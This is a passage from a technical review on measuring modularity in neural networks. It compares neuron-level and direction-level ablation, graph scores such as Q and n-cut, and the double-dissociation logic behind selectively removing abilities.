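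The results look less contradictory when the similarity of the tasks is considered. Broad abilities such as grammar and arithmetic separate cleanly, while closely related ones overlap. The 46-task study found both. Ablating the neurons selected for one task lowered scores on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 points. This drop is evidence that the domains are real, but it is also unwanted damage for a developer who wants to remove one kind of formal reasoning and keep the rest. Among the formal tasks, the average drop was 32 points. Writing malicious software and writing ordinary software are probably at least as closely related as those tasks. Selecting neurons by task cannot avoid this damage if both abilities depend on the same neurons, although the two might still use different directions in those neurons' joint activity.

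## The case for looking in directions instead of neurons

Two functions can be separable even when every neuron contributes to both. A layer's activity on any input is a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of neurons, such as neurons 1 and 2 rising together. If each function has its own directions, a researcher can remove one function by cancelling the activity along its directions, even though ablating any single neuron would harm both.

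Even in a layer of two neurons, a function can lie along a direction that involves both. Suppose a network passes on two numbers, a and b, each −1 or 1 with equal chance, through two linear neurons. Neuron 1 computes a + b and neuron 2 computes a − b. The first output is half the sum of the two neurons, which equals a, and the second is half their difference, which equals b. Function A, which passes on a, therefore lies along the direction (1, 1), in which both neurons rise together, and function B, which passes on b, lies along (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls.

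Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it. Ablating (1, 1) changes the activity (a + b, a − b) to (b, −b). The first output is then always 0, and the second is still b. The table gives the average squared change in each output.

| Ablated | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Direction (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

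Neither neuron is specific to one function, but removing each direction in turn gives a perfect double dissociation. Graph modularity doesn't detect this. Both inputs connect equally strongly to both neurons, and both neurons connect equally strongly to both outputs, so no split of the network has a Q above 0. If neuron 1 held a and neuron 2 held b, the network would compute the same outputs but split into two disconnected halves, with a Q of 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore lowers Q from the maximum for two groups to 0 without changing which functions a researcher could remove.

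### Networks that learn many tasks

The main evidence for this view comes from recurrent networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain. In 2019, one team trained networks of 256 units (neurons), teaching each network 20 tasks adapted from animal experiments. In the Anti task, the network sees a direction on a circle and has to respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, a decision-making task, it sees two stimuli at once and has to respond in the direction of the stronger one.

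For each unit and task, the team measured task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across that task's stimuli. They then grouped units with similar profiles across the 20 tasks and ablated one cluster at a time. One cluster was specialized for the Anti task and its variants. In an example network, two tasks that required attending to one input channel and ignoring the other relied on separate groups of units, and ablating either group destroyed performance on its task. A third group served all the decision-making tasks, and ablating it harmed performance on all of them.

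To compare two tasks, the team used the fractional task variance of unit i:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{V_i(A) - V_i(B)}{V_i(A) + V_i(B)}$$

V_i(A) is the unit's variance on task A. The result is 1 for a unit that varies only on task A, −1 for one that varies only on task B, and 0 for one that varies equally on both.

Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its total input. The team trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of those using ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those using tanh, which limits outputs to between −1 and 1, or a version of tanh with negative values set to zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. For a pair of tasks such as Anti and DM1, most units in the tanh networks had a fractional variance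 near zero.

That doesn't establish an absence of modules, because the measure depends on the axes. In the two-neuron example, a and b each drive both neurons equally, so both neurons have a fractional variance of 0. The team pointed out that linearly mixing the activity of a clustered network would hide its clusters. When they randomly rotated their own networks' activity, the distribution of fractional variances changed clearly.

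### Why tanh could hide the clusters

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, proposed that tanh networks do have clusters, but that these don't line up with single units. They trained networks on 15 of the tasks and studied dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that carry out one step of a task, such as holding a direction in memory. To perform well, a network should use perpendicular directions of activity for motifs that could interfere with each other.

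Whether perpendicular patterns of activity use different units depends on whether units can go negative. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products gives zero. If no unit can go negative, the sum is zero only when every product is zero. Perpendicular patterns must then use different units, so ablating one pattern's units leaves the other intact. Tanh units can go negative, so positive and negative products can cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but each uses both units.

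Positive activity doesn't guarantee separate units, however. In the 2019 results, for example, networks using tanh with the negative values cut off rarely formed many clusters. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that simple non-negative networks that keep activity low give two variables separate neurons only when the data cover a sufficiently wide spread of combinations of the variables.

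Tanh networks may not be rotated copies of ReLU or sigmoid networks, either. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compared how activity moves through the space of units in different networks. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, weak inputs produced tightly compressed paths and strong inputs produced long ones. The difference was smaller in tanh networks.

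Driscoll and colleagues based their claim about tanh networks on correlations. Steps of different tasks that drove similar sets of units in other networks also did so in tanh networks, and the resemblance was much weaker in untrained networks. They describe ablations in detail only for a softplus network, where removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only the tasks that needed a delayed response. Their work made it plausible that tanh networks had separable functions, but did not show that anyone could remove one.

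### Redrawing the axes

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran that ablation test. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix to get a new list of numbers, then divide the list into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each a special case of the next:

1. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is an ordinary set of neurons.
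2. A rotation can turn the axes but keeps them perpendicular, which is all the two-neuron example needs.
3. A bounded invertible map can also stretch the axes and tilt them towards each other. The bound limits its condition number, the ratio between its greatest and least stretch.

The third level matters when functions lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose the outputs are still a and b, but neuron 1 holds a + b and neuron 2 holds b. With any two perpendicular directions, ablating at least one disturbs the function it should leave intact. For example, ablating (1, 1) removes b and leaves a exact, but ablating (1, −1) removes a from the first output and adds half of it to the second. An invertible map can recover a by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, which puts a and b in separate blocks. Ablating either block then leaves the other function exact.

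The bound is needed because tilted axes can make ablation produce strange activity. If A lies along (1, 0) and B along (1, 0.1), the two nearly cancel when a is 1 and b is −1, leaving the activity at (0, −0.1). Ablating A turns this into (−1, −0.1), which is about ten times as long.

Saha and colleagues find the matrix by training it together with two linear readouts. One reads only from the first block and is trained on task A, and the other reads only from the second block and is trained on task B. This rewards each block for being sufficient for its task, but does not penalize it for containing information about the other. They then test whether each block is necessary. At every time step, they convert the network's activity to the new axes, set one block to zero, convert the activity back, and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task.

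They summarize the damage with the double dissociation index:

$$\text{index} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\bigr)$$

Here s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy on each block's own task when that block is ablated, and c_A and c_B are the drops on the other task. Suppose ablating block A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while ablating block B lowers it by 50 on task B and 10 on task A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Because it uses the smaller of the two own-task drops and the larger of the two drops on the other task, a selective ablation of one block cannot make up for an unselective ablation of the other.

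In these networks, complete removal would give an index of about 0.8 rather than 1, if it reduced both tasks to guessing with no side effects. This is because a response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses are right a fifth of the time.

### Results for tanh and softplus

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks and tried to separate Anti from DM1, which share no computation. In softplus networks, 74% of the units were specialized for one of the two tasks. The index was 0.59 when units were chosen by their fractional variance, 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with an invertible map. Invertible maps include rotations, so the best invertible map should score at least as high as the best rotation. The invertible map's slightly lower score suggests that the search does not always find the best matrix.

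In tanh networks, only 30% of the units were specialized. Choosing units by fractional variance gave an index of 0.00, and searching for the best permutation raised it only to 0.08. Rotation gave 0.37, and the invertible map gave 0.47. A researcher who tested only groups of units would conclude that the two tasks were inseparable, although other directions gave more than half of the largest effect one could expect.

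The 0.47 is the best result over all the block sizes and bounds that Saha and colleagues tried. They also saved the version of each matrix that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation during training. Both choices favour a high index, but they are unlikely to explain a difference this large on 500 trials per task.

### What held-out data and controls rule out

The optimization that produces these subspaces uses task labels, as does the one that produces the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, so it might create a separation instead of finding one. Testing on held-out trials rules out only the possibility that the matrix memorized particular trials. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any neural network. Such maps worked almost perfectly on randomly initialized networks in its experiments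 and generalized to unseen data. Saha and colleagues use only linear maps with a bound, which are far less flexible, but the result explains why they need controls beyond held-out data.

Their most direct controls use ten tanh networks trained on a different task. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at once, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size from 2 to 50, so only the invertible map separated the two functions:

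| Ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so ablating the motion block removes nearly all the ability to report motion. Based on the averages in the table, the index is about 0.28, out of a maximum of 0.37.

In the control experiments, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretch averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010. Flexibility alone therefore does not produce the effect. The shuffled targets are a weak control, though, because they are unrelated to the network's activity, so a map trained on them has nothing to learn whether or not the network keeps motion and colour apart.

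Real tasks that share a computation are a harder test, because the labels are meaningful but the network may have no boundary between the tasks. In the networks with 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli and with a version that adds a distracting input channel. Across all block sizes and bounds, the best index for these pairs was 0.052 for softplus and 0.002 for tanh. The search evidently does not create a double dissociation between every pair of tasks.

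These failures also make the method less useful to a developer who wants to separate closely related abilities. When the index is near zero, it might still be possible to remove one ability and spare the other, but not the reverse. For example, deleting the memory needed for the delayed task might spare DM1, but deleting the comparison that both tasks need would harm both. The index also covers only the two tasks in a pair, so it doesn't measure how ablating a block affects the other nine tasks the network has learned.

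Intervening on a learned direction can also create an effect the network never produces by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this for activation patching, which replaces a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. A direction can combine a part that varies with the input but affects nothing downstream with a part that could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second, which changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one such direction cut a language model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer component containing it had no comparable effect.

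Setting a block to zero is a different intervention, but it can also create activity that never occurs in normal operation. The 2023 paper recommends checks that would help here, such as removing the causally disconnected part of a direction and seeing whether the effect remains. Replacing a block with its average activity instead of zero would also be a useful test.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions in pretrained models. They tried to separate content (the scene) from style (how an artist renders it) in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. They trained the matrix on examples that share one property and differ in the other, such as two paintings of different scenes in the same style, so that each block would place examples that share its property close together.

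To test the blocks, they took 100 scenes rendered in 100 styles and found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, with the invertible map, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with rotation and 1.1 with permutation. For content, the three ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other image models showed the same pattern, but in ResNets even the invertible map gave ratios below 1.3.

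The language results were similar. In GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues scored how much better the grammar block was than the meaning block at finding a sentence built on the same template. A score of 0 means the grammar block was no better, and 1 means only the grammar block could do it. The score was 0 with permutation, 0.85 with rotation and 0.95 with the invertible map.

Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base lowered the retrieval ratios to about 1. The procedure also failed to separate an image of a digit from the digit's category, which is the correct result because the image determines the category. These controls support the claim that the models' activity contains separable information about content and style.

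The tests on image and language models measure retrieval, so they do not show that the models use this information separately. The paper's abstract says these functions dissociate under ablation, but Saha and colleagues describe measuring behaviour after removing a subspace as a natural next step.

In their own recurrent networks for the motion and colour task, they used regression to find the single direction that best predicted each kind of evidence. These directions accounted for 77% of the variance in motion evidence and 76% in colour evidence, yet ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information can be easy to read from a direction that the network barely needs. The retrieval results for image and language models therefore identify candidate directions for ablation, much as clustering identifies candidate groups of neurons.

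### What follows for scores defined on neurons

A group of neurons is a special case of a set of directions, so functions that can be separated by neurons can also be separated by directions, but the reverse is not always true. A low structural score is therefore weak evidence that a network's functions are entangled. Only a small share of units in the tanh networks were specialized. This correctly predicted that ablating groups of units would fail, but not that ablating a learned subspace would work.

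Any single weight matrix can be made diagonal by rotating both its inputs and its outputs (the singular value decomposition). Each rotated input then connects to at most one rotated output, so the matrix looks almost perfectly modular whatever the network does. Rotating the axes to maximize a score such as Q therefore doesn't repair the score, and something other than the weights has to determine which rotation to use. Saha and colleagues use task labels, which gives up the main advantage of structural scores.

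Neurons also remain meaningful axes in most networks, because each neuron applies its activation function to its own summed input. If a tanh unit receives a + b, its output depends on both numbers in a way that no rotation can fully undo, so functions that occupy separate directions in one layer may mix in the next. The recurrent experiments account for this mixing because they run the whole network after every ablation, while a score computed from one layer's activity leaves it out.

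Deleting a direction is practical once a researcher has found it. The operation is linear, so they can build it into the weights that read from the layer, and the model needs no extra step when it runs. In the two-neuron example, removing (1, 1) sets both weights into the first output to zero and leaves the weights into the second unchanged. Both neurons stay in the network and still carry b.

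## Why the scores disagree with one another

Two structural scores can divide the same network into different modules, or rate the same division in opposite ways. When they do, they cannot both predict which parts a developer can safely remove. Some of this disagreement arises because the scores group different units. In tanh networks, Saha and colleagues found almost no separation between groups of neurons but a clear separation between directions. Scores also disagree when they all group neurons.

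### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs drive them, or because they affect the network's output in the same way. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call measures of the first kind of similarity upstream and measures of the second downstream.

The two hidden neurons of the six-neuron network are fairly similar by an upstream measure but not by a downstream one. h1 computes x1 + x2 and h2 passes on x2, so their activity has a correlation of 0.71 over the four possible inputs. But h1 feeds only y1 and h2 feeds only y2, so their downstream similarity is exactly zero. Neurons can also be similar downstream but not upstream. For example, neurons that read the left and right digits of a sum respond to different pixels, but every answer depends on both.

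Ablation is a downstream test, because the researcher overwrites a neuron's activity and watches the output. The neuron's inputs affect the result only through the choice of replacement value. In the six-neuron network, ablating h1 harms only y1, as the downstream measure implies. Activation-correlation clustering is an upstream method. It groups neurons that respond to the same inputs, and such a group may well affect every output. This may be one reason the clusters of Hod and colleagues were often important but rarely specific to a class.

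Lange and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of measure agree in practice. They trained 270 networks to recognize MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and varied the amount of dropout and the penalties on large weights. They kept the 249 networks that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in four ways:

- **Covariance** (upstream): whether the two neurons' activity varies together across images.
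- **Input sensitivity** (upstream): whether small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
- **Output sensitivity** (downstream): whether small changes in the two neurons affect the ten outputs in the same way.
- **Loss Hessian** (downstream): whether the effect of changing one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other.

The four measures each had a raw and a normalized version. For each of these eight versions, the researchers searched for the clusters with the highest Q, then compared the resulting sets of clusters.

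The clusters usually agreed well within each family but little across the two, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that all eight measures would give similar results. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only in trained networks, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already there in 500 untrained ones. Training narrowed the gap between the families only slightly. The main exception was under a strong L1 penalty, where upstream clusters agreed moderately with raw downstream ones.

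These results come from one simple task, and Lange and colleagues note that it may not have a modular solution. They also did not ablate the clusters, so the claim that downstream clusters better predict the effects of ablation is inferred from how ablation works, not measured. The two families of scores should agree when each subtask has its own inputs and outputs, as in the double-addition task of Csordás and colleagues, but most abilities of a language model share inputs and outputs with other abilities.

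### Dropout and near-copies

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by pushing networks to spread each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The effect was strongest for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer.

The number of clusters barely changed, so Q must have risen because neurons in the same cluster became more alike relative to neurons in different clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can supply the information when dropout turns another off.

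Copying alone raises Q. Suppose a layer has four neurons in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between neurons in different pairs. The similarities within pairs add up to 1.2 out of a total of 2.0, so Q is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10. If the neurons in each pair become exact copies, their similarity rises to 1 and Q rises to 2/2.8 − 0.5 = 0.21, although the similarity between neurons in different pairs is still 0.2.

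Lange and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why dropout made the pruned digit networks of Filan and colleagues easier to split into modules by their weights. Near-copies probably receive input from and send output to the same neurons, so a weight-based algorithm would tend to group them too. If so, some of the apparent modularity in those networks is redundancy.

### Rescaling a neuron

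Weight-based scores also depend on a property of the weights that has no effect on what the network computes. If the total going into a ReLU neuron becomes ten times smaller, so does its output. A researcher can therefore divide all of a neuron's incoming weights by ten, multiply its outgoing weights by ten, and get the same network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposes a measure of model complexity, gives the general form for two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂:

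$$W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=\alpha W_2\,\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_1x+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}b_1\right)+b_2$$

This holds for any positive α. Q and n-cut depend on such choices, though the paper argues that tools for studying networks ideally should not.

In the six-neuron network, multiply h1's two incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10. The total edge weight becomes 0.1 + 0.1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.2. The degrees add up to 20.3 in the first module and 4.1 in the second, and the crossing edge from x2 to h1 now weighs 0.1. For the same two modules,

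$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{0.1}{20.3}+\frac{0.1}{4.1}\approx 0.03,\qquad Q=\frac{12.1}{12.2}-\left(\frac{20.3}{24.4}\right)^2-\left(\frac{4.1}{24.4}\right)^2\approx 0.27$$

The table adds the opposite rescaling, with incoming weights of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1.

| h1's incoming weights | h1's outgoing weight | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.02 |

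The first rescaling greatly improves the split's n-cut and slightly lowers its Q. The smaller crossing edge helps both scores, but Q also subtracts the share of weight expected inside modules by chance. That share rises from 0.50 to 0.72 because most of the weight is now in the first module. Shrinking the incoming weights further would push both scores towards 0, which is the best possible n-cut but also the value of Q for a network with no modules.

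None of this affects ablation. After the first rescaling, h1's activity is a tenth of what it was. Zero ablation still inserts 0, and the other methods insert a value that is also a tenth as large, which the larger outgoing weight scales back up. So every entry in the damage matrix stays the same.

Rescaling can also change which modules an algorithm finds. In the last row of the table, the heavy edge from x2 to h1 moves x2 into the first module, so the best two-way split becomes {x1, x2, h1, y1} and {h2, y2}, with an n-cut of 0.36. Ablating the larger module sets x2 to zero and destroys both tasks, whereas ablating {x1, h1, y1} destroys only one.

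Filan and colleagues correct for rescaling in one set of experiments, which rewarded networks during training for being easy to split. They rescale each hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. Without this step, a network might have improved its score by rescaling alone. They do not apply the correction to the fully connected networks in their main results. For convolutional networks that use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activity, they adjust the weights to account for it.

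With this correction, all three versions of the six-neuron network have an n-cut of 0.39 and a Q of 0.30. These values still depend on a convention. If the researcher fixed the size of the outgoing weights instead, so that their squares added up to 2, the n-cut would be 0.29 and Q would be 0.36.

Some other methods avoid this problem. Hod and colleagues' correlation graph uses ranks, which don't change when a neuron's activity shrinks by a constant factor. The normalized measures of Lange and colleagues divide out each neuron's scale. The clusterability score of Golechha and colleagues, however, is as sensitive to rescaling as Q. For the weights from inputs to hidden neurons, the first rescaling raises it from 0.67 to 0.99. Ordinary training probably rarely produces differences this extreme, so scores may still be comparable between networks with the same design and training. Comparing networks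 trained with different penalties is riskier.

### Limits of Q as a statistic

Network scientists found other problems with Q long before anyone applied it to trained neural networks. One, which Soligo and colleagues encountered, is that Q's null model (the random network that supplies the chance term) ignores the division into layers. In the six-neuron network, restricting the null model to connections between adjacent layers would lower the expected share of weight inside modules from 50% to 47% and raise Q from 0.30 to 0.33. Lange and colleagues doubt that a model of random connections is the right baseline when Q is computed from similarities instead of connections.

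The null model also causes the resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, derive. Merging two modules i and j changes Q by

$$\Delta Q=\frac{e_{ij}}{m}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m^2}$$

where e_ij is the weight between them, d_i and d_j are their total degrees, and m is the total weight in the network. Merging raises Q whenever e_ij is greater than d_i d_j/2m, the weight expected between them by chance. In a large network this expected weight can fall below that of a single connection, and then one connection is enough to merge two modules however clearly separate they are.

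Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is connected to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The network has 330 links and each group has a total degree of 22, so the number of links expected by chance between two neighbouring groups is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73. The actual number is one, so merging them raises Q. Q is 0.876 when each group is its own module and 0.888 when the groups are merged in pairs.

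The same thing happens in a real nervous system. Maximizing Q divides the 306 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* into four modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy searched inside these four and found 15 smaller modules in total, each of which qualified as a module of the whole network. A developer who ablated a merged module would harm several functions and could wrongly conclude that they are entangled, when the algorithm had put two separable parts together.

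Adding a setting to Q that controls the size of the modules it favours does not reliably fix this. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that a low setting merges small modules and a high setting splits large ones, and that no setting avoids both when module sizes vary a lot. There is no reason to expect the functions of a neural network to take up equal numbers of neurons.

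The other well-known problem is that many different divisions have almost the same Q. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) considers a network of k groups with similar total degree and few connections between them. Merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the network is connected, there are at least 2^(k−1) ways to merge neighbouring groups, or more than 500,000 for 20 groups. The number of near-best divisions therefore grows quickly as a network gains modules.

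The near-best divisions can also differ in their largest modules. Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network differed mostly in this way. When they merged all but the nine largest modules in each division into one group, the average distance between the divisions shrank by only 0.05%. An algorithm that always returns the same division, as spectral methods do, doesn't reveal these differences. Researchers who ablate modules from different divisions may therefore get quite different results, even if the divisions have nearly the same Q.

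Which of the two problems matters more probably depends on whether the network has been pruned. Pruned networks have few connections, so they resemble the ring. In an unpruned network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Good and colleagues show that the resolution limit can disappear when weak connections run between all the modules. But dense networks have many more near-best divisions than sparse ones.

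*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats both problems as reasons to interpret Q carefully, not to drop it. This is fair for small networks, and Good and colleagues agree that Q works well when a network has only a few modules that do not overlap or nest. Averaging over many high-scoring divisions also helps. But these remedies don't address the saturation of Q near its maximum, which Béna and Goodman found without searching for modules.

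N-cut has no chance term, but the researcher has to choose the number of modules, and the conclusion can depend on that choice. Filan and colleagues clustered 40 pruned image classifiers and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. The number of networks that were easier to split than every one of their copies was 39 with ten clusters, 40 with seven, 37 with four and none with two. They suggest that their results hold for any number of clusters that isn't too small, but a developer who wants to separate one function from everything else needs to split the network into two.

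### Scores from weights and scores from activity

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, computed Q separately from the weights and the activity of the same networks. They divided the neurons of each recurrent network into two halves and trained it with a penalty on the mutual information between the halves, which is how much knowing one half's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. In the memory task, the network receives brief pulses and has to remember two independent on-off states. In the signal task, it receives the sum of two chaotic time series and has to output each one separately.

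One Q comes from the correlations between neurons' activity and another from the recurrent weights. Three other measures, each from 0 to 1, show how far the two halves divide up the inputs and outputs. One uses the input weights, one the output weights, and one the correlation between each neuron and each output. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column shows the signal task without the L2 penalty, which keeps weights small by penalizing the sum of their squares.

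| Measure | Memory task | Signal task | Signal task, no L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q from activity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Q from recurrent weights | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Input separation | 0.62 | not defined | not defined |
| Output separation | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with outputs | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The Q values in the first two rows are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of graph. Switching from weights to correlations lowered Q in the six-neuron network, but here the activity score is higher. The penalty acts directly on activity, so it is unsurprising that the activity scores rose most.

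Comparing the last two columns is more informative, because each row uses the same measure throughout. Removing the L2 penalty nearly eliminated the modules in the weights but left the activity-based scores almost unchanged, so the halves would look separate to a researcher who measured only activity but not to one who measured only weights. The weight score also covers just one of the three recurrent weight matrices in the type of network that Tomoda and colleagues used for the signal task.

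The two scores also differ during training. In the memory task, Q from activity rose within the first 300 steps, while Q from weights rose more slowly. Tomoda and colleagues take this as evidence that functional specialization comes first and probably drives the change in wiring. But they tracked the scores in the memory task only for the ten runs that ended with clear structure, and the order could also reflect where they applied the penalty.

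In the other ten runs of the memory task, Q from weights stayed below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues describe these runs as functional specialization without a matching structure, but the one they present in detail fits that description badly. In that run, one half of the network handled nearly all of both memory states, and the other half lost most of its connections. Noise then kept the idle half's activity unrelated to that of the working half, which satisfied the penalty. Ablating the working half would presumably destroy both memories, and ablating the idle half would do very little. The low Q therefore correctly indicated that the two memories could not be removed separately, while the low mutual information wrongly suggested that they could.

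Input and output separation are useful in such cases because they show whether each half has its own task. A half that reads all the inputs and feeds both outputs scores low on them, even if its activity is highly independent. They are also closer to what ablation tests, since a half that connects to only one output can affect the other output only through the rest of the network. But Tomoda and colleagues did not ablate either half, so it is unknown how well any of the five measures predicts the damage.

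### Measuring information flow instead

Some critics of Q and n-cut argue that graph scores miss the relevant kind of modularity, because a connection's weight does not determine how much information passes through it. For example, if h1 in the six-neuron network has a bias of −2, its total can never rise above 0, so it never activates and ablating it changes nothing. But Q stays at 0.30 and n-cut at 0.40, because the graph leaves out biases.

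Modularity depends on how much one part of a network communicates to another. Mutual information does not measure this either, because two parts that receive the same input can share information without communicating. For example, neurons h1 and h2 share 0.5 bits because both receive x2, although neither sends the other anything.

One proposed remedy is to intervene. The researcher sets part B of the network to values it normally takes, but chosen without regard to the current input, and records how part C responds. The information that B sends to C is then

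$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid do(B=b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(B=b))}{P(c)}$$

where do(B = b) means that the researcher has forced B to the value b. In the six-neuron network, this gives 0 bits from h2 to h1, as it should, and 0.5 bits from x2 to h1. Rescaling h1 does not change either number.

A researcher could compute a modularity score from information exchange by finding the division of the network whose modules exchange the least information, then dividing the average exchange over all divisions by that minimum. The minimum is zero for a perfectly modular network, which makes the ratio infinite. Very small modules exchange little information because of their size, so the score also needs some correction for size. It is also unclear how to handle modules that span several layers and send information both ways.

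The bigger difficulty is computation, because intervening on every possible division of a large network is impossible. Forcing B to values drawn from its normal range is resample ablation, with the effect measured inside the network instead of at its output. The proposal would probably predict ablation results better than Q does because it already consists of ablations. Its remaining advantage over a damage matrix is that it needs data but no list of tasks. Scores that take less compute might still help narrow the search, if somebody first checks them against the intervention on networks small enough to allow it.

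## What a selective ablation proves

The comparisons so far treat ablation as the test of structural scores. Neuropsychologists similarly infer how the healthy mind is organized from which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares, and they have argued since the 1950s about how much such evidence proves.

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies traces the argument to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Patients with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, have trouble telling things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if they can still do it by touch, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because vision might just be more vulnerable to damage than touch. He asked for a double dissociation, which also requires a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

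Two memory patients show how such a pair can count against a theory. HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which memories reach long-term storage through short-term storage. But KF, who had trouble recalling even two digits, learned new material normally, which the theory ruled out. Support then shifted to theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

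Davies stresses that such arguments are inferences to the best explanation, not proofs. They also depend on damage removing parts of the mind without reorganizing the rest. Artificial networks meet this condition more easily than brains do, because researchers keep the remaining weights fixed.

How much the objections matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A scientist may want to conclude that a module is a separate mechanism for its task. A developer only needs to know that deleting the module removes the task and leaves the other tasks intact, which the ablation tests directly. Béna and Goodman also list "separate modifiability" as a property of a functional module, meaning that impairing one module should not affect how another works. If that property defines a module, a selective ablation measures modularity itself. Most of the neuropsychologists' objections concern the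 scientist's conclusion, but some also apply to the developer's.

### Opposite deficits from one pool of neurons

Suppose two tasks use the same 100 neurons, and every neuron matters equally to both. The easy task needs any 40 of them, and the hard task needs any 90. Ablating any 30 neurons then breaks the hard task but not the easy one. A researcher who ablated a cluster of 30 might call it the module for the hard task, although the network has no modules.

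Differences in module size can produce a deficit in each direction. Suppose a network has 100 neurons. Task A works perfectly if at least half of them remain and fails otherwise, while accuracy on task B equals the percentage that remain. A clustering algorithm proposes one module of 20 neurons and another of 70.

| Ablated | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | 0 | 20 |
| 70 neurons | 100 | 70 |

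Judging by the rows, the small module seems to serve B and the large one A. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a resource artefact, because both deficits come from different amounts of damage to one shared resource. The columns reveal the artefact, since ablating the large module harms both tasks more than ablating the small one does. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore requires a crossover, in which ablating each module harms the task it seems to serve more than ablating the other module does.

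Saha and colleagues' double dissociation index includes this requirement. Here the index is 20 − 70, which counts as 0. Hod and colleagues' class range compares entries only within a row, so ruling out the same artefact requires their random groups of matched size. A developer still needs the row comparisons, but the column comparisons help show that the two tasks depend on different resources.

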